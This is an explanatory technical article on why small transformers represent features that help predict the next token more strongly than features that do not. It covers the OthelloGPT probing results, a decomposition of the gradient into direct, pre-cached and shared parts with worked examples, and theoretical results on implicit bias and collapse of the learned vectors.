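# How gradient descent favours features that help predict the next token in small transformers

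## Next-token prediction and the features that do or do not help it

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, usually begin training with next-token prediction (NTP), in which the network receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to every item, or token, that could come next. Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the prediction error. It does not specify what the network should store to make its predictions. Small transformers whose contents researchers can check store more information than they need for the next prediction, but they represent the needed information more strongly than the rest.

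### How a transformer predicts the next token

A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary language models tokens are words or pieces of words, while in many of the experiments on this subject they are moves in a board game. For a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the network outputs, at every position $i$, a probability $p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_i)$ for each candidate next token, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

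$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_i)$$

The loss at a position is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The average loss over the data is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If ten continuations are equally likely, the best possible output gives each a probability of 10%. The average loss is then $\log 10$, and any single prediction of the next token will still be wrong nine times out of ten on average.

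Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the sum of the initial encoding and every layer's contribution, and a last step converts it into one score for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, where whatever one layer adds stays for later layers unless one of them removes it.

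Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At position $i$, an attention head assigns a weight to each position, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. A causal mask sets the weights on all positions after $i$ to zero, since otherwise the network could look up the token it has to predict. Information therefore flows only forwards. The network predicts $x_{i+1}$ from the vector at position $i$, but attention heads at every later position can also read from position $i$, so information there that doesn't help predict the next token can still be useful at later positions.

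Here, a feature is a quantity that one can read by projecting the residual stream onto a direction. Its value at position $i$ is $\langle w, r_i \rangle$, where $r_i$ is the stream at that position in some layer and $w$ is a fixed vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks generally store information this way. To find the direction for a chosen feature, researchers freeze the network's weights and train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the feature's true value from the residual stream. If the probe predicts well on new data, the feature is linearly readable at that layer and position.

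### Useful and useless features

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature NTP-useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token there does not compute it, and NTP-useful if every optimal predictor does. This standard is strict enough that when two features carry the same information, neither counts as useful, because a predictor can compute either one and skip the other. The definition is informal, and experiments need a more concrete one, as the Othello case will show.

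Whether a feature helps predict the next token depends on the position. Majority, one of the toy tasks of Rofin and colleagues, is an example. The first ten tokens of each sequence are drawn at random from a vocabulary of three, and each of the next ten is whichever token was most frequent among the first ten. At positions 1 to 9, the feature "most frequent token so far" is useless because the next token is random, and the best prediction is one third on each option. At position 10, the feature determines the next token.

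*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a small artificial world, with states in place of counts. A walker starts in cell 1 of a line of cells. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, choosing uniformly among the legal options, and the network's only input is the resulting list of moves. With five cells, left is illegal in cell 1 and right is illegal in cell 5.

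| Walker's cell | Legal next tokens | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 1/2 each |
| 2, 3 or 4 | left, stay, right | 1/3 each |
| 5 | left, stay | 1/2 each |

The five states fall into three classes, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. This grouping is the next-token partition: it puts together all states with the same set of legal next tokens. Here the class is also everything an optimal predictor needs, because legal moves are equally likely. (In natural text, two contexts can allow the same words with very different probabilities, and the partition would then be too coarse.)

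Telling cell 2 from cell 3 does not help predict the next token, but it does help predict the one after. The chance that the token after next is "left" is 1/3 from cell 3 but only 2/9 from cell 2, because the walker may step from cell 2 into cell 1, where "left" is illegal. After a "left", a walker from cell 2 is at the end of the line while a walker from cell 3 is still in the middle, so the best predictions differ.

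In principle, a transformer does not have to keep cells 2 and 3 apart in the meantime. A network that carried only the class from step to step would fail, because knowing that the walker was in the middle and then moved left does not determine the new class. But a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens at each new position, and the cell number is one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. It could therefore work out the class afresh every time without representing the difference between cells 2 and 3 in its final layers. However, the obvious way to find out whether the walker is at an end is to compute the count first, and the count distinguishes the two cells. Both solutions predict perfectly, so the achievable loss does not determine which one the transformer learns.

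When the data allow several solutions, the one training reaches depends on the learning procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach certain kinds of solution. Vafa and colleagues motivate the idea with the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm extrapolates better on average than any other. An algorithm can only do well on some functions by doing worse on others, and the functions it tends to learn from limited data make up its bias.

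### Othello and OthelloGPT

Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, is a harder test than the five-state lattice because it has far too many states to list. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the centre squares, and black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal move into three: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank a line of opposing discs, and it must be that player's turn. Flanking means enclosing the opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player without a legal move misses their turn. One move can recolour discs several squares away, so recovering the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

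Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the transformer now known as OthelloGPT on such lists. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of whole games cannot explain this accuracy, because the error on ordinary games rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree. The network is less exact across its full set of probabilities. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability on illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

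Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the board by classifying each square as black, white or empty. A small non-linear probe got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. Linear probes always got at least 20% wrong, which suggested that the network stored the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. OthelloGPT, which predicts moves for both players in turn, encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

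They also checked whether the predictions depend on these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction for one square to change its owner, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 without the push, which shows that the network uses the board it represents, at least in part.

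OthelloGPT needs only part of the board state to predict any one move. When games are played at random, every legal move is equally likely, so the optimal prediction is a uniform distribution over the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes OthelloGPT as learning this distribution. Two boards with the same legal moves therefore call for the same prediction, even if they differ in other ways.

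Rofin and colleagues test whether an occupied Othello square is useful for next-token prediction (NTP) by flipping its disc to the other player's colour and recomputing the legal moves. The square is NTP-useful at that point in the game if the set of legal moves changes, and NTP-useless otherwise. They exclude empty squares.

A single row shows how a move can make a useless square useful. Suppose the squares, from left to right, are empty, white, black, black, black, empty, empty, empty, and it is black's turn. Black has one legal move in this row, on square 1. If the disc on square 2 were black, that move would disappear, and if the disc on square 5 were white, black could also play on square 6, so both discs are useful. Changing the colour of the disc on square 3 or square 4 would not affect black's legal moves. Black now plays on square 1, which turns square 2 black and leaves white with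 no legal move in the row. If the disc on square 3 were white, white could play on square 6, so square 3 is now useful.

The flipping test only approximates the definition. When a move is legal because it flanks discs along two lines, flipping a disc in either line can leave it legal. The test then counts each disc as useless, although flipping both together would make the move illegal. The test may also count some discs as useful when the network could predict legal moves without them. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game OthelloGPT often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and they suggest that simpler circuits may suffice when few squares are empty.

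### What it would mean for training to favour useful features

OthelloGPT thus represents dozens of squares, each useful for predicting the next token at some points in a game and useless at others. If training favours a square's representation where it is useful, the obvious explanation is that the loss on the next token pushes the weights towards computing it there, and that this push should be missing where the square is useless. But a feature that is useless at one position can still receive a training signal from the losses at later positions and through the weights that all positions share.

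The evidence involves three senses of "bias", which are easy to confuse. One is a bias in readout, meaning that a linear probe recovers useful features more accurately than useless ones. This is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on the choice of labels. On the same network and the same boards, Nanda and colleagues got 75% accuracy from a linear probe with the labels "black" and "white" and 99.6% with "mine" and "yours". We also can't tell the cause of a gap in accuracy from the gap alone. Discs that matter for the next move may differ from the rest in other ways, such as where they lie on the board or how recently they changed colour, and any of these could make them easier or harder to represent.

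The claim that gradient descent favours useful features is about the training run, not the finished network. It means that the updates driven by the next token's loss did more to build a feature where it was useful. Testing this requires tracking the updates themselves, which Rofin and colleagues do with a measure they call influence.

Bias can also refer to how a trained network generalises. Vafa and colleagues train a network further (fine-tune it) on small datasets for new tasks and see which inputs it then treats alike. If it gives similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves, it is extrapolating along the next-token partition. They argue that probes cannot settle this, because a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the same state from a network without showing which one the network relies on. A network can therefore generalise mostly by legal moves even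 when a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly.

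## Three routes by which the gradient teaches a feature

Gradient descent changes the weights according to the gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. A transformer uses the same weights at all positions, so one weight can affect the loss along many paths. Changing a weight in an early layer changes the vectors at every position, and the change at position 5, for example, affects the prediction there and, through attention, the predictions at later positions. By the chain rule, the slope for that weight is the sum of the contributions from all these paths. Rofin and colleagues sort the paths by their relation to one chosen vector in the residual stream, which splits the gradient into a direct, a pre-cached and a shared part.

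The split builds on *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), which treats the weights at each position as separate copies $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ with equal values. The gradient is then a sum of terms $\nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$, where $L_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position $j$. Terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the position where the weights act, and terms with $j > i$ improve later predictions. Terms with $j < i$ are zero, because information flows only forwards. The later losses can produce a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction at its own position but helps later ones, which Wu and colleagues named pre-caching. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) uses the same division and calls the halves "prediction" and "state".

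Unlike either version, the three-part split isolates a feature in a particular layer and shows what a feature at one position gains from training at another. This gain occurs because the real network uses the same weights at every position.

### The three parts and their sum

Let $r_i^k$ be the residual stream at a chosen layer $k$ and position $i$. The split into three routes relies on an operation called stop-gradient. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, defines it as a function that returns its input unchanged but that differentiation treats as a constant. For example, $w \cdot w$ at $w = 3$ has the value 9 and the slope 6. With a stop-gradient on one factor, the value is still 9 but the slope is 3.

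Let $L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$ be the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on $r_i^k$. The network's predictions and losses stay the same, but the paths through $r_i^k$ drop out of the gradient. Subtracting the gradient with the stop from the ordinary gradient therefore leaves exactly the paths through that vector. Rofin and colleagues define the parts as follows:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$$

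$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ \nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)} \right]$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$$

The direct part comes from the loss on the next token and passes through the chosen vector, $r_i^k$. The pre-cached part also passes through $r_i^k$, but comes from the losses at later positions, where attention heads can read from position $i$. The sum also includes earlier positions, but those terms are zero because $r_i^k$ cannot affect their losses. The shared part is the rest of the gradient, which does not pass through $r_i^k$.

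The proof that they add up to the full gradient takes one line. The direct and pre-cached parts together contain every $\nabla_\theta L_j$ once and subtract every $\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$ once, so

$$\text{direct} + \text{pre-cached} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j - \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}(k,i)} = \nabla_\theta L - \text{shared}$$

The chain rule gives another way to write the two parts that pass through the vector. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of $r_i^k$ with respect to the weights, then

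$$\text{direct} = J^\top \nabla_{r_i^k} L_i \qquad \text{pre-cached} = J^\top \nabla_{r_i^k} \sum_{j>i} L_j$$

The two differ only in which losses supply the slope at $r_i^k$. From there both reach the weights through the same matrix.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and two positions with inputs $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The vectors at these positions are single numbers, $r_1 = w x_1$ and $r_2 = w x_2$. The prediction at position 1 depends only on $r_1$, with loss $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 - 1)^2$. The prediction at position 2 depends on both numbers, as if an attention head there had read $r_1$, with loss $L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 - 3)^2$. The losses use squared error instead of cross-entropy to keep the arithmetic short. Training starts at $w = 0$.

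The slope of $L_1$ is $(r_1 - 1)x_1 = -1$. The slope of $L_2$ is $(r_1 + r_2 - 3)(x_1 + x_2) = -6$, of which $-3$ comes through $r_1$ and $-3$ through $r_2$. With a stop-gradient on $r_1$, the slope of $L_1$ becomes 0 and that of $L_2$ becomes $-3$. For $r_1$ this gives:

- direct: $-1 - 0 = -1$
- pre-cached: $-6 - (-3) = -3$
- shared: $0 + (-3) = -3$

The total slope is $-7$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves $w$, and therefore $r_1$, from 0 to 0.7.

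If we delete $L_1$, no prediction at position 1 depends on $r_1$, but a gradient of $-6$ remains and the same step moves $r_1$ to 0.6. If we also make position 2 ignore $r_1$, its loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(r_2 - 3)^2$ and no loss depends on $r_1$. The step still moves $r_1$, but only to 0.3, because the weight that produces $r_2$ also produces $r_1$.

| Losses | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared | Total | $r_1$ after one step |
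|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ and $L_2$ | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 | 0.7 |
| $L_2$ only | 0 | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0.6 |
| $L_2$ only, reading just $r_2$ | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0.3 |

### What this predicts for useless features

If a feature is NTP-useless at position $i$, the loss on the immediate prediction does not train the model to compute it in any lasting way, so the direct part of the gradient is missing, but the other two parts can remain. Rofin and colleagues conclude that, all else being equal, a transformer should still represent useless features, but less well than useful ones. In Othello, a disc's colour may be useless now but matter a move later, and gradient from the later loss can train the model to compute it now. The same weights also compute the disc's colour at points in the game where it does matter, so they are trained there too.

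"All else being equal" is a strong condition, and it can fail in the one-weight network. If training continues to the end, $w$ settles at 1.4 with both losses and at 1.5 without $L_1$, so $r_1$ ends up larger without its direct part. This happens because $L_1$ is lowest at $r_1 = 1$, so the direct part pushes $w$ back down once it passes 1. At $w = 1.4$ the three parts are $+0.4$, $-0.2$ and $-0.2$, which sum to zero. Removing the direct part guarantees a slower start here, but it weakens the final feature only if the direct part would have kept pushing in the same direction as the others. That is plausible for the colour of a disc, since the same fact about the board helps with this prediction and later ones, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

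Useful and useless features may also differ in the other two parts. For example, a disc that matters for the current move might be more likely to matter for the next few moves. Its pre-cached part would then also be larger, and the direct part alone would not explain a gap in how well the network represents the two kinds of disc. The direct part can also be nonzero for a useless feature during training, because a feature that an optimal predictor does not use may still be a helpful proxy for something a half-trained network has not yet learned.

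### Pre-caching and circuits with two attention steps

Some computations need a feature that does not help predict the next token at any position where it occurs. The standard example is the induction head, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". At the position of B, one attention head copies in the preceding token, so the residual stream there records that the previous token was A. At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the position with this record and copies the token there, B.

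If the tokens after B are random, the record at B does not help the prediction at B and is useful only because a later position can find it. A direct gradient will not teach the network to make the record at any position, and circuit sharing can only spread a feature the network has already learned. Only the gradient from later losses, passing back through attention, can teach the network to make the record. Rofin and colleagues conclude that myopic training, which blocks this gradient, prevents the network from learning many circuits with more than one attention layer.

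Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on sequences of length $n$ only if its size grows at least in proportion to $n$. Size is the number of heads times the dimension of the vectors times the bits of precision. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with $\log n$.

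The proof uses sequences of symbol–bit pairs in which one symbol is a question mark and the rest are zeros. At a final question mark, the model must output the bit that followed the earlier one. In a one-layer transformer, the final position sees only weighted averages over the sequence, and the bits' contribution to those averages can be summarised without knowing where the earlier question mark was. The summary must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits, so its size must grow with their number. A second layer avoids this problem because the first layer can store the preceding symbol at each bit's position.

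*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly, in a small model, how a later loss builds the first step. The model, a two-layer transformer, receives $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. The loss is computed only at this final position, so whatever the first layer learns to record at the label positions comes from a later loss.

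In a version with only three trainable numbers, all starting at zero, Muşat and colleagues proved that the output layer always learns first, then the second attention layer, and then the first. The output layer needs time proportional to $N$, and the two attention layers need time proportional to $N^2$. This order makes sense because the gradient reaches the first attention layer only through the layers above it, so it is weak until those layers use what the first layer supplies. Although the second layer relies on the first layer's output, it can start learning before the first layer is trained. An untrained attention head averages over everything before it, so each label's position already holds a faint trace of its item, which the second layer can use. This trace gets weaker as $N$ grows.

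The same division appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained language models with two separately weighted stacks of layers. A state tower holds what later positions read, and a prediction tower outputs the next token. The strongest previous-token head in the state tower gave 71% to 89% of its attention to the preceding token, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 39% in the prediction tower. Heads in the prediction tower were better at the matching step. When Kim disabled the three strongest previous-token heads in the state tower, the loss on tokens that complete an earlier pair rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Disabling control heads raised it by 0.007 to 0.020 nats.

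This is good evidence for the two-step circuit, but it does not isolate pre-caching. Kim's prediction tower also reads the state at its own position, so the state tower receives gradient from the immediate loss as well. And in real text the previous token often helps to predict the next one, so the record has some use from the start.

The opposite mistake is to take later positions' use of a feature as proof that later losses taught it. Direct learning may have built the feature to help the prediction at its own position, and later positions can then read it. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis, meaning that the features useful for the current prediction are also the ones useful for later predictions.

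### Circuit sharing across positions

Circuit sharing can produce a feature at a position even if no later position uses it, because the model applies the same weights at every position. In the Majority task, the predictions need the most frequent token so far only from position 10 on. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens is enough to compute it. Once training at the later positions has produced such a head, it also counts the first four tokens at position 4, even though the next token there is random.

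To avoid this, the network would have to learn a switch that turns the head off at early positions. The loss favours such a switch only if the extra feature does harm, which it might do by taking up room that the immediate prediction needs. Monea and colleagues argue that storing context and predicting the next token compete for room within one vector. Circuit sharing therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that a feature spreads to positions that don't need it.

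Pre-caching and circuit sharing also differ in what the network loses without them. Untied training removes circuit sharing by giving early and late positions separate weights, but gradient from late losses can still reach the early weights through attention. Rofin and colleagues argue that gradient descent then still has the signal it needs to find the best solution. However, the early weights have to learn separately what the late ones have already learned.

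### What the decomposition does not establish

The three parts add up to the full gradient in any network, trained or untrained, because the proof only subtracts some terms and adds them back. This is true whichever features form, so it is not evidence that gradient descent favours useful ones. That claim depends on the size and direction of the parts over a whole training run, which only experiments can show.

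The split also depends on the chosen vector. In the one-weight example, the same total of $-7$ divides differently around $r_2$:

| Chosen vector | Direct | Pre-cached | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| $r_2$ | −3 | 0 | −4 |

The layer also matters. No attention head reads the stream after the final layer, so the pre-cached part there is zero at every position, and all the gradient from later losses counts as shared. Information in the final layer may still be there because of pre-caching in earlier layers. The claim that pre-caching taught a feature is therefore incomplete without a layer and a position.

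The shared part is the hardest to interpret because it is a remainder. It includes the whole gradient for the layers above $k$, although changing their weights cannot change $r_i^k$. It also includes some gradient from the immediate loss $L_i$, which can reach the lower layers through attention to earlier positions without passing through $r_i^k$. A large shared part therefore does not by itself indicate much circuit sharing.

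The effect of one part of the gradient on a feature depends on its direction as well as its size. If $f$ is the feature's value and $G$ is one part of the gradient, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $f$ by about $-\eta \langle \nabla_\theta f, G \rangle$, so only the component of $G$ along $\nabla_\theta f$ affects the feature. Suppose $f$ depends on weight $a$ but not on weight $b$, and $G$ is $-0.1$ for $a$ and $-5$ for $b$. The step then changes $f$ only through $a$, although $G$ is 50 times larger for $b$. The direct part can also change a useless feature if the weights that compute that feature are also used to compute a useful one.

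Monea and colleagues faced a version of this problem. They built a transformer with an extra slot after each token for making the prediction, so that the token's own slot could specialise in storing context. The storage slots received more gradient from future losses, relative to the immediate loss, than positions in a standard transformer. They called this "necessary but not sufficient", since the network might not use what it stored, so they tested the trained network with its stored context cut to the last 64 positions. This raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it did in a comparison network that used one slot for both jobs. For individual features, Rofin and colleagues use their influence measure, which compares each part of the gradient with the direction in weight space that brings the feature closer to its final value.

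## What has been proved about gradient descent in simplified models

The split into direct, pre-cached and shared parts describes a single gradient step. Proving where a whole training run ends up is much harder, and researchers have done so only for models far simpler than OthelloGPT. They train a single layer, hold some weights fixed, or replace the lower layers with vectors that can take any value.

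### Which solution gradient descent picks

When many weight settings reach the lowest loss, gradient descent ends up at particular ones, even though the loss has no term that selects them. This tendency, called implicit bias, is the part of a model's inductive bias that comes from the training procedure.

Suppose a model takes two numbers as input, which are 2 and 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 and −1 when it is "no". It multiplies each by a weight and adds the results, and a higher sum means a higher probability of "yes". Either number alone is enough to bring the loss towards zero as its weight grows. But gradient descent uses both if the weights start at zero, because every step changes them in the ratio 2 to 1. Among weight vectors of length one, the one with this ratio also gives the largest margin between right and wrong answers, which is 2.24, compared with 2 for the first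 number alone and 1 for the second.

Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies this general result to a simplified transformer. In the example, gradient descent learns to use both numbers even though neither is useful by the strict definition, so the features it favours are not exactly the features that meet the definition.

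### Tokens that occur and tokens that never do

In language, a context can have several correct continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extended the theory to this case. Each distinct context $j$ has a fixed vector $h_j$ of $d$ numbers, and training changes only the output matrix, which has a row $w_z$ for each token $z$. The score, or logit, of token $z$ is $w_z \cdot h_j$. Let $S_j$ be the set of tokens that follow context $j$ at least once in the training data, and $p_{j,z}$ the frequency with which token $z$ follows it.

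To reach the lowest possible loss, the model has to match the frequencies of the tokens in $S_j$ and give all other tokens a probability of zero. Thrampoulidis states a condition for each requirement. The data are *compatible* if some output matrix satisfies

$$(w_z - w_{z'}) \cdot h_j = \log \frac{p_{j,z}}{p_{j,z'}} \quad \text{for all } z, z' \in S_j$$

and *separable* if some output matrix satisfies

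$$(w_z - w_{z'}) \cdot h_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (w_z - w_v) \cdot h_j \geq 1 \quad \text{for all } z, z' \in S_j,\ v \notin S_j$$

Both conditions hold if $d$ is larger than the number of distinct contexts and the context vectors are linearly independent. The first matrix sets the odds among tokens that occur. The second lowers the scores of tokens that never occur, without changing those odds. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so no finite weights reach the lowest loss. Adding ever larger multiples of the second matrix to the first brings the loss arbitrarily close to it.

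Many matrices satisfy the second condition. Thrampoulidis proved that gradient descent picks the direction of the smallest one, $W^{\text{mm}}$, which has the largest margin. After $k$ steps the weights are approximately

$$W_k \approx W^* + c_k W^{\text{mm}}$$

where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix with the correct log-odds and $c_k$ grows without limit.

For example, suppose token A follows a context 75% of the time, B follows it 25% of the time, and C never does. The logits then have a fixed part, (0.55, −0.55, 0), and a growing part, $R \times (1/3, 1/3, -2/3)$. The fixed part keeps A three times as likely as B, while the growing part removes C:

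| $R$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 24.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.002% |

The growing part of the weights depends only on which tokens occur, so late in training the weights depend mostly on the set of possible next tokens. But because the context vectors are fixed, this result describes only how the model uses its features, not which features training would build.

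### Contexts with the same continuations

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, removed this restriction by making the context vectors trainable too. They replaced everything below the output matrix with one freely adjustable vector per context, on the assumption that a large enough network could produce any vectors it needed. The logits again have a fixed part and a growing part, but now the context vectors also change. If two contexts have the same set of next tokens, their vectors converge to the same direction, even if the frequencies differ:

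$$S_j = S_{j'} \;\Rightarrow\; \cos(h_j, h_{j'}) \to 1$$

Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. Suppose a second context has the same possible tokens as the first, but with A at 25% and B at 75%. The cosine similarity between the two contexts' logits is 0.05 at $R = 1$, 0.93 at $R = 5$ and 0.98 at $R = 10$. The logits for A and B still differ by 1.1 each, so a linear probe could in principle still read the difference, but it has become small relative to the rest of the logits.

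This grouping is the next-token partition, derived from the training objective. It fits random Othello games especially well because equally likely moves have log-odds of zero, so the fixed part vanishes. Two boards with the same legal moves should then end up with final vectors in the same direction, even if the boards differ in other ways.

The theory also predicts how similar the vectors of different groups should be. As an approximation, Zhao and colleagues propose that the similarity of two context vectors follows

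$$|S_j \cap S_{j'}| - \frac{|S_j|\,|S_{j'}|}{V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For two Othello boards with ten legal moves each, out of 60 possible tokens, this gives a cosine similarity of 0.88 if they share nine moves, 0.40 if they share five and −0.20 if they share none. Training should therefore also bring together boards whose legal moves merely overlap.

Zhao and colleagues proved the approximation only for very symmetric data, but the approximation also matched the transformers they trained. One had four layers and learned from about 400 distinct contexts taken from children's stories. Another had 12 layers and learned from about 100,000 contexts of a few tokens each. In both, contexts with the same continuations had closely aligned vectors. For example, the first model gave similar vectors to "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She".

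The theorem describes how the best solution under a penalty on large weights changes as the penalty shrinks to zero, rather than gradient descent itself. Gradient descent provably follows the same path in some convex problems, but this problem is not convex. The theorem also requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. OthelloGPT meets that condition, with 512 dimensions and 60 tokens, but large language models generally do not.

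In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) used the same model to study the order of learning. They used singular value decomposition to split the table of which tokens can follow which contexts into patterns, ranked by how much of the table each accounts for. In a toy dataset about organisms, the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, the model provably learns higher-ranked patterns faster. If this carries over to transformers, a feature that changes the possible next tokens in many contexts should form before one that does so in only a few.

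### When every context is unique

All these results define $S_j$ by the tokens that follow a context in the training data, which may be far fewer than those that could legally follow it. After a dozen moves, the number of possible Othello games far exceeds the 20 million in OthelloGPT's training set, so most contexts of that length occur only once and have a single continuation. If the theorem applied literally, OthelloGPT would group boards by the one move that followed each of them in training. It can't be doing this, since it predicts legal moves in games it has never seen.

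*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) argues that long contexts normally have only one continuation, a case Thrampoulidis had called "essentially improbable in practical language modeling" in 2024. If each context has one continuation and all continuations are equally common, the theory predicts neural collapse, in which contexts with the same next token share one vector and the vectors for different next tokens are all equally far apart. The vectors then no longer reflect any similarity in meaning between the contexts.

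Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 examples of an artificial language. Each input had a unique ID number, a colour word and a shape word. For example, "768 dark_red small_circle" had the answer "red_circle". With two colours and four shapes, there were eight possible answers. A network could have memorised the answer for each ID and ignored the other words, so colour and shape are useless on the training data by the strict definition.

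The networks learned colour and shape first. After 30 passes through the data, the more attributes two examples shared, the more similar their final-layer vectors were. After 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards equal spacing, especially in the larger networks. A similar pattern strengthened and then weakened in two artificial languages that were more complex, although in the one with nested grammar, networks with short vectors kept much of the shared structure.

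A simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to length one, behaves the same way. Zhao and colleagues proved, under assumptions about the starting weights, that the first gradient step moves the vectors towards the pattern of shared attributes. They also proved that the vectors are equally spaced if training reaches the lowest loss.

Repetition probably explains the first stage. On average, each colour word occurs in about 133 of the 800 examples and each shape word in about 67, but each ID occurs in only one. The gradients for colours and shapes therefore add up over many examples before the IDs have changed much. This resembles circuit sharing, with examples in place of positions. Without the scaling step, the model keeps the shared structure to the end, so the final collapse depends on details of the architecture as well as the loss.

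Language models usually see most of their data only once or a few times, so the early stage may matter more for them than the collapse after thousands of passes. Zhao and colleagues leave this open.

### What a single attention layer learns to read

The proofs about output matrices and free context vectors do not include attention. Other proofs do, but only a single layer of it. *Scan and Snap*, by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), studies which earlier tokens attention comes to favour. In their model, word order has no effect, sequences are very long, and the output layer learns much faster than the attention layer.

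Attention starts out uniform. It then moves away from common tokens, which appear before many different next tokens, and towards distinct tokens, which appear before only one. If "dog" occurs only in sequences that continue with "barked", while "the" occurs in sequences with many different continuations, attention to "dog" rises and attention to "the" falls. Among distinct tokens, those that rarely occur together with the last token of the sequence lose attention first. The changes eventually slow so much that attention settles on a mixture of tokens.

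Tian and colleagues found that gradient descent favours tokens that help prediction, but that it also favours frequent ones. It can favour a more frequent token over a rare one that identifies the next token perfectly.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the final state with a graph in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*. For each possible last token, they take all training sequences that end with it and, for each sequence, draw an arrow from the correct next token to every token in the input. Suppose the sequence "a b d" continues with a, and "b c d" continues with b. The arrows put a above b, and b above c and d. If "a b d" sometimes continues with b instead, there are arrows both ways between a and b, so neither ranks above the other. Tokens that can reach each other by following arrows form a strongly connected component.

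Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds these components. One part of the attention weights keeps growing and selects the highest-ranked component present in the input, while another part stays finite and divides attention among that component's members. Thrampoulidis found the same structure in the output weights. The proof assumes that the correct next token appears somewhere in the input, that only the attention weights are trained, and that the output layer is already set up to suit them.

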